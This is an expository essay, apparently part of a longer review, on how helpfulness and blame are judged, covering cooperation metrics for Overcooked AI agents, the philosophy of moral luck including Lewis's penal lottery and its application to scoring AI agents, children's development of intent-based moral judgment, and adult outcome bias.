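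Whether an agent counts as helpful or harmful can depend on what it is compared with. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, ask what would have happened if the agent had not been there. In their example, a young child tries to help a parent with the grocery shopping but slows them down. If an agent takes 10 tons of fish from a shared lake when a selfish agent would have taken 20, it leaves the others 10 tons more than the selfish agent would have, but 10 tons less than if no agent had been there. For agents that share a resource, the selfish comparison seems fairer, since fishers are expected to fish. For an assistant that a company adds to an existing team, it makes more sense to ask whether the team would have done better without it.

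### Did the partners need each other?

A team's success may also hide that one member did nearly all the work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, looked for this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve soup for a shared reward. They describe each action by what must be true before it and what it makes true. If one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, the pair of actions counts as an interdependence because the first made the second possible. It is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth.

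They tested four types of agent, each trained to work with unfamiliar partners, in two kitchens. In one, the cooks must pass items to each other to make any soup. In the other, each can do the whole job alone. Thirty-six students took part in the study with human partners, which gave these averages:

| Agent | Reward, cooperation optional | Constructive interdependences | Reward, cooperation required | Constructive interdependences |
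|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

COLE's teams earned more when cooperation was optional than when it was required, but had a sixth as many constructive interdependences. The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where cooperation was required, which made reward a good guide to teamwork, but only 0.19 where it was optional. People often tried to set up a handover in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, and the agents failed to respond to between 70% and 98% of these attempts. When each agent worked with a copy of itself in that kitchen, COLE and HSP both earned 120, but COLE's pairs averaged 10.2 constructive interdependences and HSP's averaged 1.8.

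In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the training reward. The agents learned to work together more, and their task rewards stayed about the same. This suggests the original agents had ignored their partners because training had not rewarded them for doing otherwise.

But more interdependence is not always better. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that passing onions is efficient only if the other cook joins in. An agent with an unfamiliar partner may be right to make its own soup, and two cooks who keep out of each other's way may be cooperating quite well. The count also measures the pair, so either cook could be responsible for a low figure. Like any count from a few runs, it can be affected by luck, and it can't be used to tell whether the cook who put down the onion meant to help or only wanted to free its hands.

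To apply the measure to another task, researchers would have to list the relevant facts about the task and how each action changes them. That is feasible for a small kitchen but much harder for a negotiation in ordinary language. Because the measure is based on handovers, it would also probably give an agent no credit for leaving fish in the lake, which is the main way agents cooperate in the fishing game.

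## Whether luck can change what an agent deserves

Removing luck from a score makes sense if the score is meant to describe the agent. But many people think that someone who causes harm deserves more blame than someone who was equally careless and caused none. If they are right, an evaluator who removes luck discards information about how much blame the agent deserves.

Enoch and Marmor give a typical example in *The Case Against Moral Luck*. Arnold and Brian each drive home drunk from a party and run a red light. Nobody is crossing when Arnold does it, but Brian hits and kills a pedestrian. Most legal systems would punish Brian much more harshly, and most people would probably blame him more too.

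This conflicts with the control principle behind Kant's argument about the good will, which limits moral assessment to what people control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) also sets out the corollary that we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in ways that neither controlled. Both ideas fit how we treat many accidents. If a woman steps on your toes, you will probably stop blaming her when you learn that somebody pushed her. But Arnold and Brian made the same choice, and neither controlled whether anyone was crossing, so the corollary implies that they are equally to blame.

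The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" for cases where luck affects how we should judge someone, and expected it to sound like a contradiction. Nagel (1979) argues in *Moral Luck* that these judgments are more than an emotional reaction to bad news. Someone rushing upstairs after leaving a baby in a running bath knows, before finding out what happened, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't.

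### Four kinds of luck

Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck. Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices a person faces, and constitutive luck is luck in their character, inclinations and abilities. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does, which is essentially the problem of free will.

Hartman's *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* illustrates three of these with five characters. Each row of the table adds a piece of luck that kept someone from doing what Killer did.

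| Character | What happens | Kind of luck |
|---|---|---|
| Killer | Drives home drunk, hits the curb and kills a pedestrian | |
| Merely Reckless | Does the same, but nobody is standing there | Resultant |
| No Start | Gets into her car drunk, but it won't start | Circumstantial |
| Works Tonight | Would have driven home drunk, but has to work and misses the party | Circumstantial |
| Scarred Childhood | Never drives drunk, because a drunk driver killed her father | Constitutive |

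Someone who wants to exclude luck might start by judging people only by their intentions. But circumstances affect intentions, since Works Tonight never had a chance to form the intention to drive drunk. We could instead judge people by what they would have intended in other circumstances, but that depends on their character, which is shaped by genes and a childhood they didn't choose. Nagel concludes that the area in which we can properly judge people seems to shrink to "an extensionless point", leaving only events that we can deplore or celebrate but not blame anyone for.

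Nagel does not conclude from this that the control principle is false, because whenever we notice that someone lacked control, that seems to him to be a reason not to judge them. But he can't give up praise and blame either, and he suspects the problem has no solution.

### Williams's lorry driver

Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a passenger in the cab would not feel because people can have it only about things they did or took part in. Others will rightly try to comfort the driver, but they would have doubts about him if he cheered up too easily. He may also want to do something for the family. Williams suggests asking whether learning that an insurer had paid them would settle the driver's unease. If so, he sees the death much as an outsider would.

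Nagel says that the driver in this example has nothing to reproach himself for, so the example does not show that luck can make an innocent person guilty. Moral luck arises if the driver was slightly negligent, for instance by not having his brakes checked. He would then blame himself for the child's death, but if there had been no accident, he would have blamed himself only a little for the missed check.

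Enoch and Marmor suspect that agent-regret comes partly from doubt about whether one was really blameless. A driver can always wonder whether he could have braked sooner. They therefore imagine a case without that doubt. A hundred people will die unless you pull the right one of two handles. You can pull only one, and you have no idea which is right. You guess wrong, and they die. Enoch and Marmor think it would be irrational to reproach yourself. They also point out that if people can feel agent-regret while knowing they did nothing wrong, the feeling is a poor guide to blame.

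This is a good reply about blame, but the driver may still owe the family something. Susan Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, which, like generosity, goes beyond what justice requires. Someone who apologizes and offers help after a faultless accident shows this virtue, and we can admire them without thinking they were at fault.

### Denying that results affect blame

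Michael Zimmerman accepts the control principle and explains the difference between the two drunk drivers by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. Brian is responsible for more things than Arnold, including a death, but he is not more blameworthy.

Enoch and Marmor agree, and they distinguish whether someone is blameworthy from how other people should respond. Punishment and public anger can have purposes besides giving people what they deserve. For example, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the philosophy of law, the state can't lock up every drunk driver, but it can threaten all of them with prison if they are unlucky. People can also have to bear losses from bad results without being to blame. An investor whose sound investment fails did nothing foolish, but she has no right to get her money back.

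Nagel argues that results determine what a person has done, and Brian has killed someone. Enoch and Marmor reply that an act has many true descriptions, and we don't blame people under all of them. Suppose Brian's victim was about to discover a cure for AIDS. Brian then prevented the cure, but few people would blame him for millions of deaths. So the fact that he killed someone doesn't settle how much he is to blame. A death was a foreseeable result of Brian's drunk driving, but it was also a foreseeable result of Arnold's.

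David Enoch (2019) supports this view with the example of a basketball coach choosing who will take the last shot in a tied game. We judge whether the choice was rational by the odds at the time, even if the player misses. Anyone who thinks moral judgment works differently needs to explain why. Williams thought that some decisions can be justified only if they succeed. His example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art without knowing whether he will be any good. Nagel replies that success may change how the painter feels about his choice without justifying it morally.

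Matt Talbert (2024) compares two pairs of assassins. In the first case, either assassin's shot alone would have killed the victim. In the second, both shots were needed. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributed more to the death in the first case or the second. But Talbert observes that someone who switched theories would not blame the assassins any more or less. If the size of a person's contribution to a result doesn't affect how blameworthy they are, the result itself probably doesn't either.

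It is harder to deny that luck in circumstances matters. Zimmerman holds that Works Tonight is as blameworthy as Killer, because she would have freely done the same thing. In his own example, George shoots Henry for insulting him, while Georg would have shot Henrik but is deaf and never hears the insults. Zimmerman considers them equally blameworthy, although Georg is not to blame *for* anything. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who lives in a peaceful utopia and has never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny, so she would collaborate with a regime like the Nazis if she lived under one. It is hard to believe that she is as culpable as someone who actually collaborated.

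### Accepting that results affect blame

Hartman rejects the control principle and thinks that luck in results, circumstances and character can all affect how much blame a person deserves. One of his arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, compares three would-be murderers with the same plan. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird gets in the way of the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman thinks Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only luck separates them. Only luck separates Off-Target from Bulls-Eye too, so he argues by analogy that Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

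However, someone who denies resultant luck can say that all three are equally to blame, since being interrupted by a sneeze is no better an excuse than having a bird get in the way. Circumstances seem to matter more when we compare a Nazi collaborator with someone who would have collaborated but had moved to Argentina. But this pair is much less like Off-Target and Bulls-Eye, because the emigrant never planned to do anything wrong.

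Michael Otsuka takes a more moderate position. He thinks that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided all blame, but that once they take a wrongful risk, a bad result can make them more blameworthy. This would explain why we judge Brian, who took a wrongful risk that turned out badly, so differently from Cynthia, a careful driver in Enoch and Marmor's article. Cynthia kills a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly, but she has done nothing wrong.

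Otsuka's view describes our reactions well, but Zimmerman's distinction can explain them too. Brian is responsible for a death and the victim's family has a claim against him, but he may still be no more blameworthy than Arnold. Those who accept resultant luck need a case in which the result still seems to change the degree of blame even though scope, compensation and punishment are irrelevant. Without such a case, those who reject resultant luck have the better argument about results, although Jenny's case suggests that they should not extend it to every kind of luck.

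### Results as evidence

Norvin Richards, Judith Thomson and other philosophers argue that we react differently to different results because we seldom know exactly how careless or determined someone was, and harm gives us some evidence.

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis considers whether successful murder attempts are punished more severely because success is evidence of determination. Determined attempts involve more planning and effort, so they are more likely to succeed. Suppose that 80% of determined attempts and 40% of halfhearted ones succeed, and that the two are equally common. Out of 200 attempts, 120 succeed, and two thirds of those were determined. Of the 80 that fail, a quarter were determined. A court that punished only success would be too harsh on the 40 halfhearted attackers who succeeded and too lenient on the 20 determined ones who failed. Lewis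 says success is too unreliable a sign of determination, especially when courts have other evidence. He adds that it would be unjust to punish people by age even if older criminals tended to be more determined than younger ones.

The standard objection to the evidential answer uses a case in which we have the same evidence about both people. If recordings showed Arnold and Brian equally drunk, driving at the same speed and paying equally little attention to the road, we would learn nothing more about Brian from the accident, but many people would still blame him more. If results mattered only as evidence, this difference in blame should disappear.

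A defender can reply that people find such a stipulation hard to follow. They may still assume that Brian was more careless, and some experiments suggest that they do. The objection fails if the difference disappears once people really believe that both drivers were equally careless. Any difference that remains may be a habit from ordinary life, where results usually are informative. This reply is plausible, but it explains why people judge as they do and does not by itself prove them wrong.

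The evidential answer works better for luck in circumstances. Enoch and Marmor imagine Green, who murders Orange, and White, who was about to do the same when he found that Green had already done it. Green tells White that White is just as bad. White answers that perhaps he is, but nobody will ever know for sure. With the two drivers, a recording could outweigh the evidence from the accident and even show that Arnold was more reckless. But evidence about what White would have done can rarely be as good as evidence about what Green did.

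### Lewis's penal lottery

Lewis looks for a way to justify punishing successful attempts at crime more harshly than failed ones without assuming that the person who succeeds is worse. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee kills his victim and the state executes him, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence.

Lewis first imagines an open lottery in which a criminal who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death has to draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and dies if he draws a short one. Lewis then replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, in which the criminal dies if a stand-in for the victim dies. Re-enactments are impractical and would kill innocent people, but the original crime can serve the same purpose. The criminal loses the lottery if his victim died, and wins the short sentence if the victim survived,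 which is how the law already treats Dee and Dum.

On this account, Dee is no guiltier than Dum and has only lost a lottery they both had to enter. Lewis notes that if the victim's risk was exactly 50%, the state could even reverse the rule and execute those whose victims survived. The odds would be the same, and nobody would think the victim's survival made the criminal guiltier. Using the crime itself as the lottery also means the court doesn't have to measure the risk, because the criminal automatically faces the same risk as the victim.

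Lewis is unsure whether such a lottery would be just. Dee and Dum are treated equally in that both face the same odds, and we often accept lotteries as a fair way to share out benefits and burdens. But one of them dies and the other goes home after a short sentence, although they deserve the same. Lewis thinks the lottery's defenders have the better arguments but are probably still wrong, though he can't say why.

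### Two copies of one agent

Suppose two fishing companies, each on its own lake, use copies of the same AI agent with identical instructions and data. One month, both copies skip the usual survey of the stock and order a normal catch. In one lake, a disease has already killed most of the fish, and the catch removes the rest. The other lake is fine.

If these copies can deserve blame at all, Zimmerman would say both deserve the same amount, though one is also responsible for an empty lake. Hartman could say the unlucky copy deserves more. Otsuka would first ask whether skipping the survey was wrong. If the survey would have cost more than it was worth, neither copy is to blame.

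The evidential answer changes most when we compare two copies of an AI agent. Stipulating equal evidence about Arnold and Brian is artificial because no recording could show everything that went on in their heads. With the copies, the companies can check that the model, instructions and data were the same. If they were, the empty lake is no reason to think worse of one copy than the other, but it may be a reason to think worse of both. If it shows that the agent skips surveys when it shouldn't, the company with the healthy lake has just as much reason to replace its copy.

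Probabilistic policies add a complication. Suppose replays show that the agent skips the survey 30% of the time, and this month one of two copies with the same policy skipped it while the other did not. Lewis distinguishes the luck of hitting or missing, which doesn't affect how people act, from luck in being tempted, which does. The random draw inside a policy is like luck in being tempted because it affects what the agent does, so someone who excludes only luck in results would still judge the copies differently for what they did this month. Under the policy standard, both get the same score, and each has a 30% chance of skipping the next survey.

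### Luck in training

An agent does not choose its training data, its developers or the rewards they give it. If we ignore the disease in the lake because the agent had no control over it, it may seem that we should also ignore the effects of training, in which case no agent could get credit for being cooperative.

Hartman makes this point against philosophers who exclude some kinds of luck because those kinds would make morality unfair. It may be unfair to blame Killer more than Merely Reckless, but it seems just as unfair to blame either of them more than Scarred Childhood, who would have driven drunk too if her father had lived. A completely fair morality could hold people responsible only if they had created themselves from nothing, which is impossible. Hartman concludes that anyone who appeals to fairness must either exclude all three kinds of luck and give up responsibility, or stop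 using fairness as an objection to any of them.

Zimmerman would ask what an agent would have done with a different history. This helps little with AI, because developers can often train the same initial network either to cooperate with its partners or to exploit them. Every agent built from that network would have cooperated after some kinds of training and defected after others, so all of them would receive the same judgment. Zimmerman concedes that his method cannot remove luck in traits that are essential to who someone is. If training is essential to who an agent is, the method cannot remove luck in training either.

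Eduardo Rivera-López proposes to stop the slide by accepting luck only where we could not hold anyone responsible without it. Responsibility requires us to accept some luck in character and circumstances, but not in results. Hartman replies that this assumes what it needs to prove, namely that we should accept no more luck than necessary.

A cooperation score can avoid this problem more simply, because there is a reason other than fairness to exclude results. A company that wants to know what an agent is like needs a score that includes the effects of training, since training made the agent what it is. The disease in the lake is not a fact about the agent, so the score can leave it out. Hartman's argument is aimed at people who appeal to fairness, so it doesn't count against this reason, though it does count against a developer who says that a high score is credit the agent has fairly earned.

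### Scores without praise or blame

We often judge people without saying what they deserve. Nagel points out that a person can be envious while behaving perfectly, and that we still call them envious even though they can't help it. He finds it puzzling that we morally condemn people for such traits, but merely describing someone as envious isn't puzzling. Similarly, a bank may refuse a loan to someone who has just lost her job through no fault of her own, because it expects her to have trouble repaying it. The bank need not think she deserves the refusal. A score can likewise predict how an agent will treat its partners without implying anything about what the agent deserves.

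If AI agents deserve neither praise nor blame, the control principle gives us no reason to ignore luck when we score them, because it restricts only moral assessment. Neither Hartman's claim that results can increase blame nor Zimmerman's claim that they leave the degree of blame unchanged would apply to these agents. Part of Zimmerman's distinction would still be useful, because we may want to know which agent's actions emptied the lake.

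The evidential answer still holds in full, because it concerns what we can infer from results. So does Enoch's argument that we should care about judgments that ignore luck because how well someone acted in the circumstances they were given predicts their future behaviour better than the result does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often use past results to predict behaviour anyway, although, as with the dice, they would predict better from the choice itself when they can see it.

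Lewis's lottery may even work better for AI agents than for people. A developer who penalizes an agent only when it causes harm is running a similar lottery. If the penalty is 10 points, the agent loses an average of 8 points for an action with an 80% risk of harm and 4 for one with a 40% risk, and the developer doesn't have to measure either risk. Lewis worried that equally guilty people would suffer unequally. If agents deserve nothing, that worry doesn't apply, and the developer only needs enough trials for the penalties to average out.

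The people who build and use the agents can still deserve blame. Suppose two developers skip the same safety test and only one of their agents empties a lake of fish. The arguments about resultant luck apply to these developers as fully as they do to Arnold and Brian. If Enoch and Marmor are right, the developers are equally blameworthy, but that doesn't settle who should pay for the lost fish. An insurer could charge both the same higher premium for skipping the test and pay out only for the lake that was emptied.

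## How children weigh intentions against outcomes

Young children often judge an accident by the damage it does, while older children pay more attention to what the person was trying to do. Psychologists have long treated this change as a sign of moral maturity. If the more mature judgment were also the correct one, this development would support judging AI cooperation by intentions.

### Piaget's cups

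In 1932, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget reported that as children grow older, they shift from judging actions by their outcomes to judging them by the intentions behind them. In one pair of his stories, a well-meaning child accidentally breaks 15 cups and a disobedient child breaks one. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) reports that six- and seven-year-olds thought the child who broke 15 cups was naughtier, while older children chose the disobedient one.

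Piaget's explanation was that young children get their rules from adults and notice that punishment usually follows damage. Later they work out rules with other children and have to see things from someone else's point of view. He wrote that taking intentions into account "presupposes cooperation and mutual respect".

The cup stories are a poor test of how children weigh intentions because they change the damage and the intention at the same time. Suppose a child gives one point of naughtiness for each broken cup and ten points for disobedience. The clumsy character, who broke fifteen cups, gets 15 points, and the disobedient one, who broke one, gets 11. The child then judges the clumsy character naughtier, even though disobedience matters to her as much as ten broken cups. Also, neither character meant to break anything. When later researchers kept the damage the same and varied only the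 intention, even some three-year-olds took the intention into account.

Children's answers also depend on how the experimenter tells the story and words the question. Hilton and Kuhlmeier (2019), in *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation*, describe an experiment about a girl called Anne who hits an animal. Young children mostly went by the outcome when asked whether it was okay for Anne to hit an animal, but more of them considered whether she had meant to do it when asked whether she was good, bad or just OK. A child could reasonably take the first question to be about hitting animals in general. In another experiment, three-year-olds tended to go by the first bad thing they heard about, whether it was an intention or a result.

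Studies with better methods still find that when intention and outcome conflict, children under about five give outcomes more weight than older children do.

### Accidents and failed attempts

Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, tested 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one pair, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, and Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. After each story, the experimenter asked whether the character was "a bad, naughty boy" and whether he should be punished. The table shows only the children's first answers, which earlier questions could not have influenced.

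| | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

The children gave intentions more weight when judging naughtiness than when deciding on punishment. There was no gap between the two at age four, but the combined gap for accidents and failed attempts was 26 percentage points at age five and 46 at age eight.

As children get older, their judgments of naughtiness seem to change before their judgments of punishment. In the first story each child heard, older children were less likely to want to punish an accident, and judgments of naughtiness statistically accounted for 75% of this age difference. Judgments of punishment accounted for only 28% of the age difference in naughtiness. Children were also less likely to want to punish the accidental culprit if they were first asked whether he was naughty (30%) than if they were asked about punishment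 first (52%). About a quarter called him naughty in either order.

Cushman and colleagues conclude that children acquire a new idea of wrongness, based on what a person meant to do, and that this idea then restrains their wish to punish. The evidence for this sequence is indirect because the researchers tested each child only once instead of following children through the change. The effect of question order is more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned the order, but it only shows that thinking about naughtiness affects children's judgments about punishment at that moment.

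The youngest children also had trouble with the task. Cushman and colleagues discarded 28% of the four-year-olds' responses because the children had misremembered what the character wanted or did. In a preliminary test, the usual mistake was to deny that a boy wanted to break a mirror when the story said he did.

The order of the stories also affected the results. In the first story the children heard, only judgments of accidents changed with age, and about 70% of children condemned failed attempts at every age. In the second story, only judgments of failed attempts changed with age. Cushman and colleagues suspect that the first story draws children's attention to one feature, such as a broken mirror, and that they then look for the same feature in the second.

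### Puppets instead of stories

If young children find spoken stories hard to follow, they may do better when they can watch the events. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin (2018), in *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, showed three- and four-year-olds a puppet duck struggling to open a box with a toy inside. One rabbit tried to help, but the box stayed shut. Another rabbit jumped on the lid to keep it closed, but the duck got the toy anyway. The experimenter asked the children which rabbit was nicer and which should get in trouble.

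Four-year-olds called the failed helper nicer 90% of the time, and chose the failed hinderer for punishment just as often. Three-year-olds did little better than chance when the hinderer slammed the lid only once. When it slammed the lid three times, making its aim clearer, they favoured the failed helper 79% of the time on both questions.

Outcomes still had some influence. When both rabbits tried to help and only one succeeded, four-year-olds called the successful one nicer 71% of the time and chose the other for punishment 67% of the time. When both tried to hinder, neither age group reliably distinguished between them.

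This is good evidence that three-year-olds can use intentions, but the test was easier than Cushman and colleagues' in several ways. The experimenter told the children that one of the rabbits should get in trouble, so they only had to decide which. Neither failed rabbit made much difference to the result, since the duck couldn't open the box even with the helper and got the toy despite the hinderer. A child who judged the rabbits by what they caused would have had little basis for choosing between them. And the study included no accidents. Most of the four-year-olds in Boston also condemned a failed attempt when they heard about it first, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Young children have more trouble excusing someone who means well but does harm than condemning a failed attempt to do harm.

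### Punishing and choosing a partner

In Martin and Cushman's dice game, adults who could leave a partner cared more about the partner's choice than adults who could only reward or punish. Martin, Leddy and colleagues (2022), in *An Earlier Role for Intent in Children's Partner Choice Versus Punishment*, looked for the same difference in 166 children aged four to nine. Each child heard 12 stories about deliberate harm, failed attempts at harm and accidents. For half the stories, the child decided whether a parent should punish the culprit, for example by taking away his dessert. For the other half, the child decided whether someone should invite the culprit or another child to an event, such as a baseball game.

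Answers to the first kind of question influenced answers to the second, so Martin and colleagues based their main results on the first six stories each child heard. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of children who chose punishment.

| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Ages 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 52–83% | 36–68% | 17–47% |
| Failed attempt | 43–74% | 42–69% | 78–95% |

The youngest children tended to punish accidents, while the oldest excused them and punished failed attempts about as readily as deliberate harm.

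Children's partner choices followed a different pattern. At every age, children preferred to invite someone else after a failed attempt, but they showed no clear preference after an accident. We would expect this from children who ignore accidents, since the child who caused one would seem no worse to them than the other child.

One result doesn't fit. Four- and five-year-olds avoided a culprit who had tried to do harm and failed, but did not reliably avoid one who had tried and succeeded. Both culprits meant harm, so intentions alone can't explain the difference. The groups were small, so it may be due to chance, but it is a reason to be cautious in drawing conclusions about the youngest children.

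The children also explained their punishment and partner choices differently. Among eight- and nine-year-olds, 34.5% mentioned intentions when explaining their punishment decisions and 5.5% mentioned character. When explaining their choice of partner, 14.5% mentioned intentions and 21.8% mentioned character, for example by calling someone a "nice girl". Martin and colleagues did not test these differences statistically. If the differences are real, older children choosing a partner think about what someone is generally like, which is closer to the policy standard than to judging a single intention.

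*Cognitive and affective processes in children's third party punishment* (Arini et al., 2025) let children punish people they believed had really been disloyal or unfair, instead of asking them for advice about imaginary culprits. From about age seven, children punished failed attempts more harshly than accidents. Earlier studies of actual punishment had found this only from late adolescence.

### Infants and the U-shape

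Hamlin had used the puppets and the box with infants in a 2013 study. Experimenters held out two puppets and recorded which one each infant reached for. Eight-month-olds preferred a failed helper to a successful hinderer, even though the box stayed shut in both shows. They also preferred a failed helper to a failed hinderer, but had no preference between two puppets with the same intention. Five-month-olds preferred a successful helper to a successful hinderer and showed no preference when either puppet had failed.

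This suggests that by eight months infants judge by intentions, provided that they prefer helpers in the first place. The best-known evidence for that preference is a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, in which one character tries to climb a hill and another either helps it up or pushes it down. Infants of six and ten months preferred the helper. Many laboratories have since repeated the experiment in a joint project called ManyBabies 4. Their paper, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, reports evidence against the preference. The preference may be weaker than earlier studies suggested, appear at a later age or not exist.

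ManyBabies 4 did not test failed attempts or use the box, so it does not refute Hamlin's 2013 result. But its failure to replicate the best-known experiment makes related findings less certain, and the result for failed helpers needs its own large replication before we can conclude much from it.

Infants may still recognize kindness in other settings. In *Friend or Foe?*, Buon, Jacob and colleagues (2014) showed ten-month-olds films of two men. One comforted a girl and pushed over a backpack, and the other pushed the girl over and caressed the backpack. The infants preferred the man who comforted the girl, although both men made the same movements. But he also made the girl happy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the infants were responding to his intention or to the result.

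Margoni and Surian, writing before the ManyBabies result, took the infant studies as evidence of a U-shaped path in which infants judge by intentions, preschoolers rely more on outcomes, and school-age children return to intentions. They argue that the basic moral idea stays the same throughout. A preschooler who answers questions about a story has to remember it, weigh two conflicting facts and hold back the obvious response to the damage. Infants who reach for a puppet don't have to do any of this, and older children have enough self-control to manage it.

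Self-control probably explains part of the shift, but it does not easily explain why children consider intentions when judging naughtiness or partners before they do so when judging punishment. These judgments concern the same stories and seem to require the same memory and understanding. Margoni and Surian could reply that children asked about punishment pay more attention to the damage, which makes their response to it harder to hold back. The puppet study fits part of their account, since three-year-olds did well when they could see what each rabbit was trying to do. But those children also had to answer an experimenter's questions, so being questioned cannot fully explain young children's difficulty with intentions.

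The evidence for the U-shape also comes from different tests at different ages, since infants reach for puppets and older children usually judge stories. If further studies fail to confirm the infant results, the remaining evidence shows only a gradual increase, from the preschool years on, in the weight children give to intentions.

### Are older children right?

None of these explanations shows that older children use the right standard. If they have become better at working out what other people want, they have information they lacked before, but it doesn't follow that they should judge by it. Children also become better at telling which classmates are rich, and that is no reason to choose friends by wealth. Similarly, greater self-control lets a child hold back an angry reaction to a broken mirror, but it doesn't show that the reaction was wrong.

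Correcting a mistake about the facts is different. Suppose a girl condemns Jack because she thinks he meant to break the mirror, then changes her mind when she learns that he didn't mean to. Her first judgment was mistaken by her own standard, but she judged by intention both times. We can therefore learn from her change of mind which standard she holds, but not whether it is correct.

Young children may also have been judging carelessness rather than the outcome. In Martin and colleagues' version of the mirror story, the box stands next to the mirror and Jack sneezes as he throws the ball. A child might reasonably think that he should have walked over and put the ball in the box. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Pawson argued in 2009 that young children condemn accidents because they assume that harm comes from carelessness, while older children have learned that careful people have accidents too.

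A calculation shows how this could produce the shift. Suppose a young child thinks that half of all people are careless, that careless people break something on one visit in five, and that careful people do so on one visit in 100. If a visitor breaks something, the child would put the chance that the visitor was careless at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%. An older child who makes the same assumptions, except that careful people break something on one visit in ten, would put the chance at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. Both children want to blame carelessness and disagree only about how often careful people have accidents.

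In support of this account, preschoolers were less likely to condemn a girl who dropped a puppy if she had been holding it securely and it jumped. Cushman and colleagues reply that the children may have thought the puppy caused its own fall, and that carelessness does not explain why judgments of naughtiness change before judgments of punishment. But they give the evidence considerable weight, and Hilton and Kuhlmeier cite further studies in which young children treated preventable accidents much more harshly than unavoidable ones. If carelessness explains even part of the shift, young children's judgments are weaker evidence than they first appear that children judge simply by outcomes.

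Treating later judgments as better would also, awkwardly, mean that adults are right to give outcomes more weight again. Martin and colleagues found that eight- and nine-year-olds punished successful harm and failed attempts about equally, but adults given the same stories punished successful harm more.

The argument for considering intentions when choosing a partner needs a basis other than age, such as how well intentions predict behaviour. Martin and colleagues accept that intentions sometimes predict behaviour badly. For example, someone may always intend to be on time but always be late, and anyone waiting for them should go by their actual arrival times.

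## How adults judge accidents, by people and by machines

Adults are better than young children at telling accidental harm from deliberate harm, but results still affect their judgments. The effect is small when they say whether an act was wrong and much larger when they decide on a punishment. It can appear even when they know the odds and believe that results shouldn't count.

### Rating a surgeon by the patient's survival

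Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

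A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the physician knew. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving the students all the information the physician had. The risk was 8% whether or not the man survived, so the result was not evidence of how good the decision was. They call it outcome bias when people rate a decision by its result in these conditions.

Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points. The students rated the successful case higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed case higher in 9%, and both the same in 46%. But every student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, so the experiment may have understated the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues changed this part of the design when they repeated the experiment with 692 people, and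 found the effect again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

In the other experiments in the 1988 paper, students who were asked said they should not consider results, but they did so anyway. They were also more willing to let someone make a decision for them if that person's last decision had turned out well. Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn to judge decisions by their results because this usually works, and then also do so in cases where it doesn't. A death also draws attention to the argument against operating, which was just as strong before the operation.

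### Wrongness, blame and punishment

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) separated several judgments that earlier researchers had often treated as one. In one of its stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner, whether she believes the heat will do so, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight stories of this kind and asked separate groups of 160 people how wrong the act was, whether it was permissible, and how much blame and punishment the person deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

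| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly mattered for judgments of wrongness, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Jenny's beliefs and desires mattered more, even for blame and punishment. Belief also counted for more than desire, which seems reasonable, because someone who serves a guest cake they believe is poisonous does wrong even if they don't want to hurt anyone.

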